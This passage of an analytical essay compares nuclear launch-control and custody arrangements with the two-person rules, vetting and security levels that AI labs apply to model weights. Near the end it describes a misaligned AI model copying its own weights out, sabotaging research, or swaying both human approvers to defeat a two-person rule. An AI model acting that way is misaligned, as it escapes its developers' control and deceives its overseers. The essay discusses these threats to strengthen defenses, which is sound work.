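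Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, proposed requiring the defense secretary to certify that a nuclear launch order was valid, meaning that it really came from the president, and the attorney general to certify that it was legal. Either could delegate this. The requirement wouldn't apply "under conditions of enemy attack".

Several bills in the current Congress deal with first use:

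- The Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act (H.R. 669 and S. 192), from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, would require Congress to approve a first strike.
- The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act (H.R. 3564), from Representative Scott Peters, would require the defense secretary to certify to Congress that an order for a first strike was valid and legal.
- H.R. 2603 and S. 1219 would make it US policy not to use nuclear weapons first.
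- H.R. 8902 would have the defense secretary notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order without a declaration of war.

Only the first two would add anyone whose agreement the president needs. The others would still make it harder to launch quietly or casually.

Another idea is to require the people next in line for the presidency to agree to a launch. The Arms Control Association describes a version in which the president, the vice president and the speaker of the House must all agree. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Top Scientists Release Plan for Changing US Nuclear-Use Protocol* argues for officials like these because they have won elections, they could lawfully inherit the launch power anyway, and the president can't fire them for refusing.

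| Whose agreement the president would need | Can the president dismiss them? |
|---|---|
| Congress (Markey and Lieu) | No |
| Defense secretary (Peters) | Yes |
| Defense secretary and attorney general (Betts and Waxman) | Yes |
| Vice president and House speaker (line of succession) | No |

Under the refusal model, the second column matters most. The president picks the defense secretary and can fire them, which Knight-Boyle also sees as a serious weakness. A determined president could therefore get past a requirement that the secretary certify the order. But the requirement would still force a named person to take legal responsibility, and to overcome a refusal the president would have to fire that person publicly, or at least in front of several witnesses.

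The vice president is harder to remove but is usually the president's political ally, so the speaker may be the only one independent of the president, and only when the other party controls the House.

Knight-Boyle's strongest objections are that a second approver might be dead, unreachable or unwilling to agree during an attack, and that a veto over the commander in chief would probably fail in court. Feaver and McKeon also had constitutional doubts. In response to the first objection, the Union of Concerned Scientists notes that the government already claims it could pass launch authority smoothly to a successor if the president died. If it can reach a successor in time to take over, it should be able to reach one in time to agree. That's a good reply, although reaching several people is harder than reaching one. Allowing any available successor to approve would help, but it would also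 let the president keep asking successors until one agreed.

Limiting the rule to first strikes would remove most of the time pressure and put Congress on firmer constitutional ground, since it has the power to declare war. But someone would have to decide what counts as a first strike. McKeon gave the easy case of an enemy missile on a launchpad, with good intelligence that it was about to be launched at the United States. Most cases would be less clear, and a president who wanted to avoid the rule could claim that an attack was imminent.

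Some proposals are milder. *The President and Nuclear Weapons*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, suggests a full legal review across government of every prepared strike option, with the defense secretary's approval. Other proposals would require the president to consult advisers but not to follow their advice. These measures would help a president willing to listen.

None of this is likely to become law soon. According to Dumbacher, few members of Congress have signed on to the bills limiting first strikes, even though 61 percent of Americans in one poll were uncomfortable with sole authority. Any bill the current Congress hasn't passed will lapse when it ends in early January 2027.

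Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best available arrangement while nuclear weapons exist, and that the only real solution is to eliminate them. That seems too pessimistic about first strikes. Her practical objections are mostly about a president who has to answer an attack within minutes, and they are much weaker when nobody has attacked and the president can reach the vice president and the speaker by phone.

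## Has a nuclear key ever been held outside the chain of command?

Yes, and the clearest case was in Britain, where launching American missiles required one key from the British government and one from the American. The United States also left its bombs with a civilian agency for some years, and it still keeps bombs in Europe for allied aircraft to carry. The last two arrangements restrained generals and allies, but neither let anyone stop an American president from using the bombs.

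### American civilian custody, 1947–67

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a board of five civilians appointed by the president, took over the army's bombs at the start of 1947 under a law Congress had passed the year before. Supporters of the law feared that military control would produce a thoughtless arms race and bypass democracy (Wellerstein, 2012, *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*). The law also let the president direct the commission "from time to time" to deliver weapons to the armed forces, so the commission could keep the bombs from the generals only as long as the president allowed.

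The United States had few bombs to guard at first. In April 1947 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, David Lilienthal, told President Truman that the country had about 13, none of them assembled. The number was so secret that the written report left it blank, according to the US Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978).

The armed services wanted custody of the bombs. Their main argument was that soldiers can't rely on a weapon they have never handled. Kenneth Nichols, the general who made their case in 1948, repeated it in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Kenneth Nichols, 1986* (1986), saying that "it takes a sergeant to discover all the bugs in a weapon." The services also objected on principle to the check that divided control placed on them. Their 1948 memorandum warned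 that when two masters control one function, "there is room for failure to act on an essential matter."

The commission replied that the bombs were too complicated for the military to maintain. This was partly true, but Wellerstein finds other motives in Lilienthal's journals. Lilienthal thought the military was far too eager to use the bomb, and he wanted to protect his new agency's jurisdiction.

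The dispute reached Truman in July 1948, a month after the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. He had sent B-29 bombers to Europe without atomic bombs, and the army, navy, air force and Joint Chiefs of Staff all wanted custody of the stockpile. Truman refused and announced that custody was a proper job for civil authorities. This is probably the best evidence that the commission's independence mattered, because the president heard the opposing case from an agency with its own legal standing even though the whole military leadership was on the other side. The decision was still Truman's, and the defense secretary recalled him saying that it might be possible to reconsider after the autumn elections.

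By 1950 the commission's hold on the bombs was thinner than the law suggested. At one storage site, code-named Baker, it had eleven employees working alongside about 500 military personnel, who did the guarding, inspection and routine maintenance under its supervision. Custody then passed to the military in steps:

| Year | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1950 | Bombs without their nuclear capsules went to Britain, Guam and aircraft carriers |
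| 1951 | The air force received a small number of nuclear capsules for Guam |
| 1952 | The military gained custody of weapons overseas, and of as many at home as readiness required |
| 1955 | Bombs above 600 kilotons, about 40 times the Hiroshima bomb, could go to bases and ships but stayed in the commission's custody |
| 1956 | Release of the remaining weapons became automatic in a defense emergency |
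| 1959 | The military gained custody of every weapon at its bases and on its ships, about 82 percent of the stockpile |
| 1967 | The military took the rest |

The commission often had little say. When its chairman, Gordon Dean, learned in April 1951 that the Joint Chiefs had asked for nuclear capsules, he telephoned the White House, but Truman had already decided to approve the request. *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, a White House summary, quotes Dean describing the transfer as the end of the commission's "civilian responsibility" for part of the war reserve. Another commissioner already thought the commission's custody was "an empty concept".

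Civilian custody of the largest bombs became nominal. The Atomic Energy Commission first sent civilian custodians to bomber bases and ships. The defense secretary complained that a civilian aboard, however well disguised, could reveal to an enemy what a ship was carrying. From 1956 the commission appointed the commanding officers of the ships and bases as its custodians. On paper a captain answered to the commission for the bombs, but the captain's career depended on the navy. Two institutions were still formally responsible for the bombs, but one person controlled them, and that person also commanded the ship that would use them.

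The automatic release went further by removing the need for a specific decision by the president. In a memorandum, the Atomic Energy Commission and Department of Defense (1956) agreed that certain emergencies, which a senior commander could declare, would transfer all the commission's finished weapons to the military. A 1960 revision gave the Joint Chiefs or higher authority the power to order the transfer. The order came with a code word that both agencies had agreed on in advance, and if the word was right, the custodian had to release the weapons immediately. By then the custodian, like a missile crew, checked that an order was authentic but did not judge whether it was wise.

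In the early years, a custodian who refused a general would have forced the general to go to the president, which was the purpose of the scheme. Refusing the president would have been unlawful and probably futile, since the site's guards were soldiers. The commission could therefore do no more than argue with a determined president and delay him.

A practice alert in June 1955 revealed serious delays in getting authorization and notifying the custodians. Crews who loaded one of the big bombs before the president released it had to unload it to install the capsule. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Strategic Air Command was ready to bomb North Korea when the Korean War began in June 1950, but it had no nuclear bombs. Whether that was good or bad depends on what you think the command would have done with them. The historian Wellerstein suspects that a more casual attitude to the bomb in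 those years could have led to disaster, which seems a reasonable guess.

Divided custody also made the two organizations distrust each other. The US Department of Defense describes this distrust at Sandia Base, where they worked together, and Lilienthal complained that nobody had told the commission about a planned exercise with the commission's weapons.

Wellerstein points to several causes for the end of civilian custody rather than a single decision. The Soviet threat was growing, later commissioners fought less hard than Lilienthal, and newer bombs had their nuclear material sealed inside, which left no separate capsule for a civilian to keep. But he warns against blaming the technology, because designers could have kept the parts separate if civilian custody had been the priority.

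In the end the commission gave up the key voluntarily. It had made a series of concessions, each for a sensible reason, and by 1966 it had little left worth defending. It held only about 6 percent of the stockpile, in storage sites that the military ran. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed handing over the rest, which would eliminate 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. President Johnson agreed in February 1967.

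### Two keys for Thor, 1958–63

Britain had more bargaining power because the missiles stood on its soil. From August 1958, the United States sent 60 Thor missiles to four bases in eastern England. Crews from 20 Royal Air Force squadrons operated them and Americans looked after the warheads, according to Kirtland Air Force Base. Under a February 1958 agreement, the two governments had to decide jointly on any use of the missiles. To launch a Thor with a live warhead, a British officer and an American officer each had to turn a key.

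Thor used a 2-of-2 scheme, as a Minuteman launch center does, but its two keyholders answered to different governments. Both Minuteman officers answer to the same president, who can have either of them replaced. With Thor, the president could replace only the American officer, and the prime minister only the British one. A leader who met a refusal from the other country's officer had to persuade that country's government. Of the arrangements in this section, this comes closest to a key outside a leader's control.

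Each government could veto the launch of the 60 missiles they shared, but not the other's decision to start a nuclear war. The United States had thousands of other weapons it could use if Britain refused, and Britain had its own nuclear bombers if the United States refused.

Neither key could have withstood force. The American officers worked on British bases, among British servicemen. If Britain had decided to take the warheads, the Americans could have protested and perhaps disabled something, but they couldn't have held out for long. This is an inference from the setting, and nobody has described such a plan. The dual key depended on each government valuing the alliance more than the missiles.

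US law required the United States to keep possession of its warheads, and American lawyers and legislators disagreed about whether a two-key system met that requirement. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired Congress's joint committee on atomic energy, argued that the system amounted to joint control. The Defense Department replied that the United States still had full possession because the American officer could always prevent a launch. That isn't convincing, since the British officer could prevent one too. The ability to prevent a launch is different from possession, and the department equated the two because the law required possession.

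During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Thors were at a high state of readiness. Twigg and Scott (2000), drawing on archives and the testimony of RAF officers, found that the missiles nevertheless played no part in the diplomacy. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan was inclined to use them to avoid escalation, presumably by offering to stand them down. Neither government ever asked its officers to launch, so neither key was really tested.

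The delay caused by requiring both governments to agree is hard to measure for the same reason. They had to agree within the few minutes that a Soviet missile attack would allow, and in 1958 their officials discussed how to commit forces in Britain to an attack. If the prime minister had been asleep or a telephone line had been down, the missiles might not have been launched. Both governments accepted that risk, probably because Thor was never their only means of retaliation.

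The arrangement ended largely because Britain would have to pay for maintenance after five years of American funding, and because better long-range missiles were arriving in the United States. The keys had little to do with it. According to *PGM-17 Thor Nuclear Missile*, the United States announced in May 1962 that it would stop supporting the missiles after October 1964. Britain announced the end of its program at about the same time, and the last squadrons closed in August 1963.

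### American bombs and allied aircraft

NATO leaders agreed in December 1957 to keep stocks of American warheads in Europe, ready for allied forces to use in a war. Americans would have custody, which the Defense Department defined as enough control that taking a weapon without permission would require "an act of force". The host country would guard the site against outside attack, and its crews would operate the aircraft or missiles.

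For slower weapons, this worked well in theory. An American custodian kept a part the warhead needed to explode, such as the arming plug, and inserted it only when an authentic release order came. For the Nike Hercules, an anti-aircraft missile that had to be ready at short notice, the Americans kept the arming plug and rocket igniters and controlled the firing console. They took the same precaution inside the United States. As late as January 1969, federal custodians controlled the arming plugs at Nike Hercules sites where state National Guard troops ran the missiles, because the Guard's members weren't Defense Department employees.

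The need to launch quickly weakened the custody scheme in Europe. By early 1960 some allied squadrons kept two aircraft on 15-minute alert, and the rules allowed a few of these to have bombs already attached. The custodian of an armed aircraft was apparently little more than a sentry. One such custodian, a young soldier, told Harold Agnew that he wasn't sure how he would stop a German pilot.

Congress's joint committee asked whether the United States still had custody of a bomb hanging under a German aircraft. Anderson thought that attaching the bomb ended American custody. Representative Chet Holifield was prepared to accept that the United States kept custody while the aircraft was guarded on the ground, but he had no doubt that custody ended once "the wheels are up". The Defense and State departments maintained that it continued both on the ground and in flight. A declassified memorandum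 published by the National Security Archive records the committee's view that American custody was "fictional" and that the allies in fact had joint possession.

The committee had no key, but it could hold hearings and inspect bases. According to Papers Past's *N.A.T.O. Allies Have Nuclear Warheads*, a 1965 press report, officials had given Congress the impression in 1958 that the warheads would stay under separate American lock and key. Within months the committee learned that the military had mounted some of the warheads on allied weapons. Holifield led an inspection tour in late 1960 and reported that the executive branch had made secret arrangements with allies without telling Congress. He recommended electronic locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO Europe. Another National Security Archive document shows that the committee had asked Agnew and John Foster, a fellow weapons scientist,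 to look into such locks that year.

Holifield's committee may have done more to protect the weapons than the custodians did. Unlike a sentry, its members could report that a control was failing without accusing their own commander. The coded lock they chose as a remedy strengthened Washington's control of the weapons without giving anyone else a say.

The American custodians were independent of the allies but not of their own government, since the US Army or Air Force appointed them. NATO's supreme commander, who would request the weapons, was also the American general in command of the custodians who would release them. Custodians were supposed to refuse an ally that lacked authorization, but refusing an authentic release order meant disobeying a superior. An allied government could keep its own pilots on the ground, but the United States could use American aircraft instead.

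A government that objected could also refuse in advance, as France did, and much more effectively than any pilot. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, France wouldn't accept the stockpile plan, or nuclear weapons for any forces on French territory, unless it had primary control.

| Arrangement | Who held the keys | Who appointed them | Effect of one refusal | What the US president could do about it |
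|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC custody | Civilian custodians, later also military commanders | The commission, whose members the president chose | The military had to wait | Order the release |
| Thor | A British officer and an American officer | Each one's own government | The missile stayed on the ground | Replace the American, but only negotiate over the British officer |
| NATO sharing | American custodians, with allied crews to deliver the weapons | The US military and the allied governments | The allied aircraft flew without the bomb, or not at all | Replace the custodian, or use American aircraft |

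Trust was a problem from the start. The National Security Archive's *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962) shows that in May 1962 the Kennedy administration briefed the committee on its decision to resume sending weapons for allied forces. A month later Kennedy ordered the locks. They made the arrangement easier for both sides to trust, because an ally could no longer get much use out of a stolen bomb and Congress had less reason to worry about sentries.

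NATO sharing has outlasted both of the other arrangements. PrivacyTools' *Nuclear sharing* reports that about 100 American bombs were in Europe as of 2021, guarded by US Air Force units, with the codes in American hands. Sharing probably lasted because it gives the allies a visible part in their own defense and a veto over their own aircraft, while Washington gives up nothing it needs. In June 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the United States was discussing whether to place nuclear weapons in more European countries. Walberque (2026), in *FT article on expanding NATO nuclear sharing*, thinks the headline exaggerated what was probably a report to allied ministers on changes to the existing system.

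### A laboratory whose guards worked for its director

In Pakistan, the person who needed checking was Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist in charge of the Khan Research Laboratories (KRL), which enriched uranium for the country's bombs. His network supplied enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. A centrifuge design resembles model weights more than a stolen bomb does, because it can be copied for several buyers while the owner keeps the original.

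The laboratory had a large security staff. According to an account that Tahir (2009) posted, its security officials had unquestioned authority and Khan paid them himself. Reforms under General Pervez Musharraf, who took power in 1999, required them to report to the military as well. Until then, the guards could keep outsiders away from the laboratory but were in a poor position to stop its director.

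Tahir explains that only the president could question what Khan imported or exported. General Zia ul-Haq, Pakistan's ruler until 1988, had given Khan this freedom in return for results, and Khan delivered them. After Zia died, the president, the army and the prime minister shared power for eleven years, and Khan made most of his deals in that period. None of the three had been given the job of watching him, and the elected leaders had little involvement in nuclear matters.

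People still disagree about whether Khan acted alone. In 2004 he confessed to sole responsibility, and Musharraf denied that anyone in authority had approved. Khan partly retracted his confession in July 2008, telling the Associated Press that the army had supervised a shipment of used centrifuges to North Korea in 2000 and that the shipment must have had Musharraf's consent (Fox News, 2015). Pakistan's foreign ministry replied that the case was closed (Fox News, 2015). A government official quoted by DefenceTalk insisted that nothing had happened after Pakistan set up a formal nuclear command authority in 2000.

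Neither of Khan's statements is reliable. The confession suited the government that held him. The retraction came while Khan was campaigning for an end to house arrest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-nuclear chief alleges army role*. The other evidence is mostly inference:

- The physicist Pervez Hoodbhoy told AFP that such transfers were impossible without permission from the security apparatus around the nuclear sites.
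- Mishra, writing for an Indian defense institute and so hardly neutral, makes the same argument from the army's control of transport, and quotes the former prime minister Benazir Bhutto's disbelief that Khan "did this on his own".
- Newsline (2004), a Pakistani magazine, reported that the intelligence service had intercepted an air force aircraft in 1999 that was allegedly carrying nuclear material to North Korea. Khan received a reprimand and kept the job until 2001.

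If the report about the aircraft is right, some officials knew by 1999 at the latest, and it is hard to believe that nobody in uniform helped. But officials could have known about a deal without approving it, and none of this shows that a head of state gave an order. Tahir treats the extent of the government's knowledge, and even its involvement, as open to debate, which seems right.

The security staff would have failed whether Khan acted alone or with the army's approval. In the first case, the people who should have reported him depended on him for their pay. In the second, they were watching a sanctioned operation and had nobody outside it to tell. Moving them under the military fixes only the first problem. An outside inspector with access to the shipping records might have helped with both.

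### The Soviet coup of August 1991

On 18 August 1991, senior Soviet officials put President Mikhail Gorbachev under house arrest at a holiday estate in Foros, Crimea. The plotters included the defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, and the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service. Three people had briefcase terminals for authorizing the use of nuclear weapons. They were Gorbachev, Yazov, and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseev, who also supported the coup.

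*Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) translates the best evidence about the president's terminal, which is testimony to the prosecutors who investigated the plot. Nine officers looked after the terminal at Foros in shifts of three. Under the rules they carried out only the president's orders, but they belonged to the General Staff, and the KGB controlled the gate and the telephone lines.

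At 16:32 on 18 August 1991, the officers with Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase lost all their communications except a radio telephone to a nearby exchange, which stopped answering soon after five. General Valentin Varennikov, one of the coup plotters, told the senior officer on duty that this was how it should be, that it would last 24 hours and that Gorbachev knew all about it. The next morning KGB border guards turned away the relief shift, who had no radio or television in their quarters and hadn't heard about the coup. An officer at the gate gave them a transistor radio so that they could find out.

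In Moscow, staff told Viktor Boldyrev, the colonel responsible for the president's link, that a rock slide had cut the cable. When he heard the news on the radio, he realized that this was false. A superior then ordered him to bring the terminal and its officers back to Moscow, but he couldn't telephone the officers until a deputy head of the KGB allowed the call. They left the estate by two in the afternoon and flew out that evening on the president's plane, after erasing the terminal's memory.

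The officers who held the president's key had a boss who had joined the plot, and they took the key away when their superiors told them to. The witnesses had good reason to present themselves as confused and obedient, but several people's accounts agree on the times and the sequence of events.

What happened to the rest of the system is much less certain. Operators in Moscow deactivated the terminals of Yazov and Moiseev after losing the president's, according to Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet missile officer whom Tsypkin cites. Tsypkin found no evidence that Vice President Gennady Yanaev, whom the plotters presented as acting president, ever received a terminal. Boldyrev testified that the whole command system was useless without the president's terminal. But Yuri Maslyukov, who oversaw the Soviet arms industry, said that the General Staff could still launch a retaliatory strike without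 presidential authorization, and Blair reached a similar conclusion. Both views could be right if the normal route no longer worked but a backup did, although that is a guess.

The heads of the missile forces, the navy and the air force reportedly agreed to stop the coup plotters from sending orders to the nuclear forces or switching the command system to manual control. A 2011 book review quoted on the blog Vukutu describes General Yuri Maksimov of the missile forces as the leader of this pact. Tsypkin attributes the agreement to "well-informed sources", and the evidence that the commanders doubted the coup comes partly from the memoirs of the air force chief, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov. He wrote them after the coup had failed, so he was likely to say he had opposed it whether or not he had. No launch order ever came, so the pact, if it existed, was never tested.

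If the story is true, the commanders had information about the person giving the orders that an underground missile crew lacks. They could see Yanaev's hands shaking at a televised press conference, and they could see that Boris Yeltsin, the elected leader of Russia, was resisting. Tsypkin thinks that several officers didn't want to hand the symbol of power to a man who might lose and then face Gorbachev's revenge. That motive is less flattering than loyalty to the constitution, but it may be more dependable. Uncertainty about who would be in charge the next week gave each officer a reason to wait.

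These commanders weren't institutionally independent, since Yazov was their superior and could have tried to replace them. RESDAL, a network of defense researchers, points out that the army as a whole did not mutiny. Yazov himself halted the troops around Yeltsin's headquarters, on Shaposhnikov's advice, and pulled them out of Moscow the next day. The nuclear forces were probably safe because no faction controlled every part of the system and the plot collapsed within three days, so nobody knows whether the pact would have lasted through a longer crisis.

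The caution also left the Soviet Union, for those three days, without a president who could have judged a warning of attack. Roald Sagdeyev, a Soviet physicist, told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that he worried about whether the country's leaders could have correctly assessed a threat that appeared on radar. On 21 August the foreign minister said that the command structure of the missile forces had not changed "in any way", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush, Soviet Official Offer Reassurances on A-Arms* (1991). That was at best incomplete, given what had happened to the president's terminal. Gorbachev's answers about nuclear control on 2 September did not reassure the American senator Sam Nunn (National Security Archive, 2021).

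The Moscow Times quotes the chief prosecutor, Valentin Stepankov, as concluding that the generals and the KGB had controlled the nuclear forces all along, whatever the briefcase symbolized. Yeltsin inherited the briefcase that December. In 1992 Time reported that his set worked only together with the one held by Shaposhnikov, by then in charge of the defense ministry, and that a third set at the ministry could replace either of them. Taken literally, this report describes a 2-of-3 scheme in which the military held two keys, so it could have acted without the president unless some other safeguard prevented it.

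Yeltsin and Vladimir Putin changed who controlled the president's surroundings but, as far as Tsypkin could tell in 2004, not the launch system itself. Yeltsin broke up the KGB and put bodyguards, government telephones and wartime bunkers under separate agencies. Putin returned some of the KGB's powers to its main successor but kept those three under agencies that answer to the president. This makes it much harder for plotters to cut off a Russian president, and it also leaves fewer people in a position to refuse him.

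## What have AI labs copied so far?

AI developers have copied the requirement for a second approver, and they are starting to copy the vetting of personnel. None of the leading developers appears to have given a key to anyone outside its own chain of command. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, but those evaluators can only observe and report.

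The two-person rule came to AI through computer security, and a leak at a spy agency was an important step.

### The NSA after Snowden

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing secret documents that Edward Snowden had copied from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Snowden was a contractor working as a system administrator, a job in which one person can move other people's files without looking suspicious. Within weeks, the agency's director, General Keith Alexander, told Congress that the NSA would introduce a two-person rule for its system administrators. Ashton Carter, the deputy defense secretary, compared it to the rule for nuclear weapons.

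The NSA's two-person rule for system administrators is a closer precedent for model weights than the rule for warheads, because a thief can copy a file without anything going missing. Administrators do hundreds of routine things a day, too many for a second person to watch, so the NSA had to choose which acts needed one, such as copying data to a removable drive. Keith Alexander, then the agency's director, also planned to cut the number of system administrators by about 90 percent, mostly through automation.

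In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA had only partly carried out its announced plans for controlling these powerful accounts, and that staff hadn't consistently locked its server racks.

The two-person rule also didn't address the programs that Snowden exposed. One of them, the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, had gone through the proper channels and had a secret court's approval. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law didn't authorize it. Administrators working in pairs could have kept that program running without breaking the rule.

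### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 report on the theft of model weights gave AI labs a common scale for security. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, RAND identified 38 ways to attack a lab and defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should usually stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
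| 3 | Cybercrime gangs and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hackers |
| 5 | Those hackers' top-priority operations |

RAND's security scale first covers insiders at level 3, and RAND advised cutting the number of people who can access the weights. The scale doesn't cover misuse by the company's own leaders.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that works with the labs, writes that today's best practices don't meet level 5. It thinks the labs probably won't reach that level before AI can automate AI research, unless something changes.

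### What the developers have said

Anthropic has given one of the clearer public accounts of how it protects model weights. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called ASL-3. It listed two-party authorization for access to model weights among more than 100 security controls, and also described limits on how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights.

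The speed limit on outgoing data may be the better protection against two people working together. Suppose the weights take up a terabyte and the connection to the outside carries a megabyte per second. Even if both approvers were in on the theft, copying the weights out would take more than eleven days, which would give others time to notice. The limit works a little like a coded lock, because the people on site can't get past it just by agreeing with each other.

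Anthropic's policy at the time covered basic insider threats, but it explicitly excluded insiders working for a foreign state and "sophisticated" insiders, roughly meaning people who have or can request lasting access to the systems that process the weights. Keyholders fit that description almost by definition, so in 2025 the people with the most access were largely outside the policy's stated aim. Anthropic was candid about the exclusion, which probably reflected what a company could honestly promise.

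OpenAI described a similar control in June 2024. Anyone who wanted access to storage containing model weights needed approval from more than one person, and the permission expired after a set time. Under the nuclear rule, two missile technicians watch each other for the whole task, but a second approver in a computer system may click a button and go back to other work. After that, one person might be able to act alone until the permission expires.

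Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly. The 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework recommend a security level for each dangerous capability, with higher levels for models that could automate AI research.

These are all the companies' own descriptions, and companies can change their practices before they update their public documents. An announcement that a control exists also doesn't show how often staff get around it, as the NSA's experience suggests.

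### A draft standard for level 5

The task force's draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to adapt government practice. Version 0.1, published in March, is meant for a lab that is close to fully automating AI research. Its threat model is an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion.

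The draft is not binding. It is meant to let labs reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029 if they choose to, so it concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetting programs. Thiergart and colleagues thank contributors including the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, but note that contributors don't necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

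The company would give every position one of five sensitivity levels, based on its access to the protected models and critical infrastructure, and review these levels every year. The lowest level covers ordinary corporate jobs, and the highest covers the custodians of the weights.

| Level | What the person agrees to | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard confidentiality agreement and monitoring | Baseline checks, rescreening every 18 months |
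| 2 | The same as level 1 | Periodic criminal checks and account audits, as at level 1 |
| 3 | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs | More monitoring than at level 2 |
| 4 | Rules on dual authorization, giving notice of travel | Interviews with the person and with references |
| 5 | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving | Interviews as at level 4, intensive monitoring, rescreening every 13 months |

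As in the nuclear programs, a company would rescreen people who move to a more sensitive job or whose behavior triggers a warning, and it could suspend someone's access while it investigated a problem. New staff could get provisional access, with extra safeguards, before their vetting was finished, much as the Air Force grants interim certification.

Over four years, a custodian would be rescreened three times and someone at the lowest level twice. That is a surprisingly small difference between a person who can help unlock the weights and a person who works on the company's payroll, so most of the extra scrutiny of custodians would have to come from the monitoring between screenings. The Defense Department's program for nuclear personnel also relies mainly on continuous observation, but it depends on commanders who know their people, while the draft puts more weight on computer records.

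### Two approvals for the weights

The draft takes its definition of dual authorization from the US government's standard catalog of security controls, under which two authorized people must approve a command before it runs. The catalog also suggests rotating the job among different people to make collusion harder, advice Blaze also took from banks and casinos.

Thiergart and colleagues add that at least one level 5 custodian must take part in any operation on the weights. They want cryptography or approval software to enforce this, for example by splitting a key so that neither person holds the whole key. Each company would decide which other commands need two approvals.

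Requiring one custodian is weaker than it may sound. Suppose a lab has four custodians and ten people at level 4 who can act as the second approver. The table compares the draft's minimum with some alternatives. The last column assumes, like the earlier model of officers refusing an order, that each person independently refuses half the time.

| Who must approve | Pairs that can do it | Fewest refusals that block it | Chance the order is blocked |
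|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of the 14 | 91 | 13 | 0.1% |
| One custodian and any other approver (the draft's minimum) | 46 | 4 | 6% |
| Two of the four custodians | 6 | 3 | 31% |
| Two named custodians, with no substitutes | 1 | 1 | 75% |

The draft's rule improves on letting any two people approve, because a thief at level 4 would have to recruit one of the four custodians rather than any of 13 colleagues. But a leader with a bad order would have 46 possible pairs to try, and would succeed about 94 percent of the time even though everyone in the example is as likely to refuse as to comply. A lab could adopt a stricter rule than the minimum, but this would cause delays, because two named people are sometimes both asleep.

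The dual-authorization control also doesn't require the second approver to understand the request. The Air Force requires each member of a pair to be able to recognize a wrong act by the other, which is probably harder with software. An engineer might ask to move the weights to a new cluster for a training run, and the approver would see a plausible reason and a file path. Nothing on the screen would show whether the cluster belonged to the company's research team or to a private project of the chief executive. The draft leaves the detailed procedures for each level to a separate framework document, so the requirement may appear there.

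### Rooms with two people in them

The physical rules are closer to the nuclear model. The draft's protected areas, called Red Zones, have no windows or wireless devices. People enter through two interlocking doors designed to stop anyone from following an authorized person inside. Two authorized people must be present at all times. Anyone below level 5, including a level 4 employee or an outside repair technician, needs a level 5 escort throughout the visit, and the company must log what the visitor does.

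This is essentially a no-lone zone. The Air Force requires two escorts for an unqualified visitor, while the draft requires only one, although the rule that two authorized people be present may have the same effect.

The Red Zones contain smaller, more tightly controlled areas called Weight Enclaves, which house the systems that work directly with the weights. Every program must pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature before it runs there, so nobody may write and run code on the spot. A physical limit on how much data can flow out is meant to prevent theft even if the other protections fail. Larger transfers must leave on encrypted physical media.

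The draft requires any computer that can reach the protected network to be in a Red Zone, including those in offices in places like San Francisco. Read literally, this means a researcher without level 5 clearance would need an escort all day to work at a desk. A lab with hundreds of researchers would be tempted to clear most of them to level 5, and then the custodians would no longer be a few trusted people. In the example above, raising the number of custodians from 4 to 14 brings back the first row of the table, in which 13 people have to refuse. A company could avoid this by keeping its list of approvers for weight operations much shorter than its list of people who may enter the rooms, but the draft's rule on dual authorization requires only "at least one SenL-5 custodian" (SenL is its abbreviation for sensitivity level).

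Thiergart and colleagues also count a misaligned AI model, one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, as a kind of insider threat. Such a model might try to copy its own weights out of the company or sabotage research. They think defenses against state hackers would also help against this threat, and have left measures aimed specifically at AI for later versions. The omission matters more as AI does more of a lab's work. If people rely on a model to check requests before they approve them, the model could influence both approvers at once. That could defeat a two-person rule in the same way as taking two bank managers' families hostage did.

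### How far a company can vet its own staff

The draft has every employee fill in a "Private SF-86". The SF-86 is the long questionnaire that Americans complete for a security clearance, with questions about foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal history. Employees would make similar disclosures in the private version, and the company would check them against sources a private employer can lawfully use.

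Thiergart and colleagues call their whole scheme the strongest feasible private-sector approximation of government clearances, but they doubt that it is enough. They list whether it is enough first among the draft's open problems and suggest that labs may need government help through classified contracts, information sharing or new legal powers. They also cite the weakness of private vetting as a reason for dual authorization, since a second approver limits the harm from anyone the screening missed.

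Their doubt seems justified. A company can't search intelligence files to check whether a foreign service has been cultivating one of its engineers. Lying on an employer's form is usually only grounds for dismissal, whereas lying on the government's form is a federal crime. Even the government's checks missed Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow. The threat in the draft is a state with a billion dollars to spend, which could afford to support a promising student for years before they applied for a job.

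Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, also thinks labs need outside help. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, also by Nevo, proposes a national program to reach level 5 that would cover personnel security along with hardware and software.

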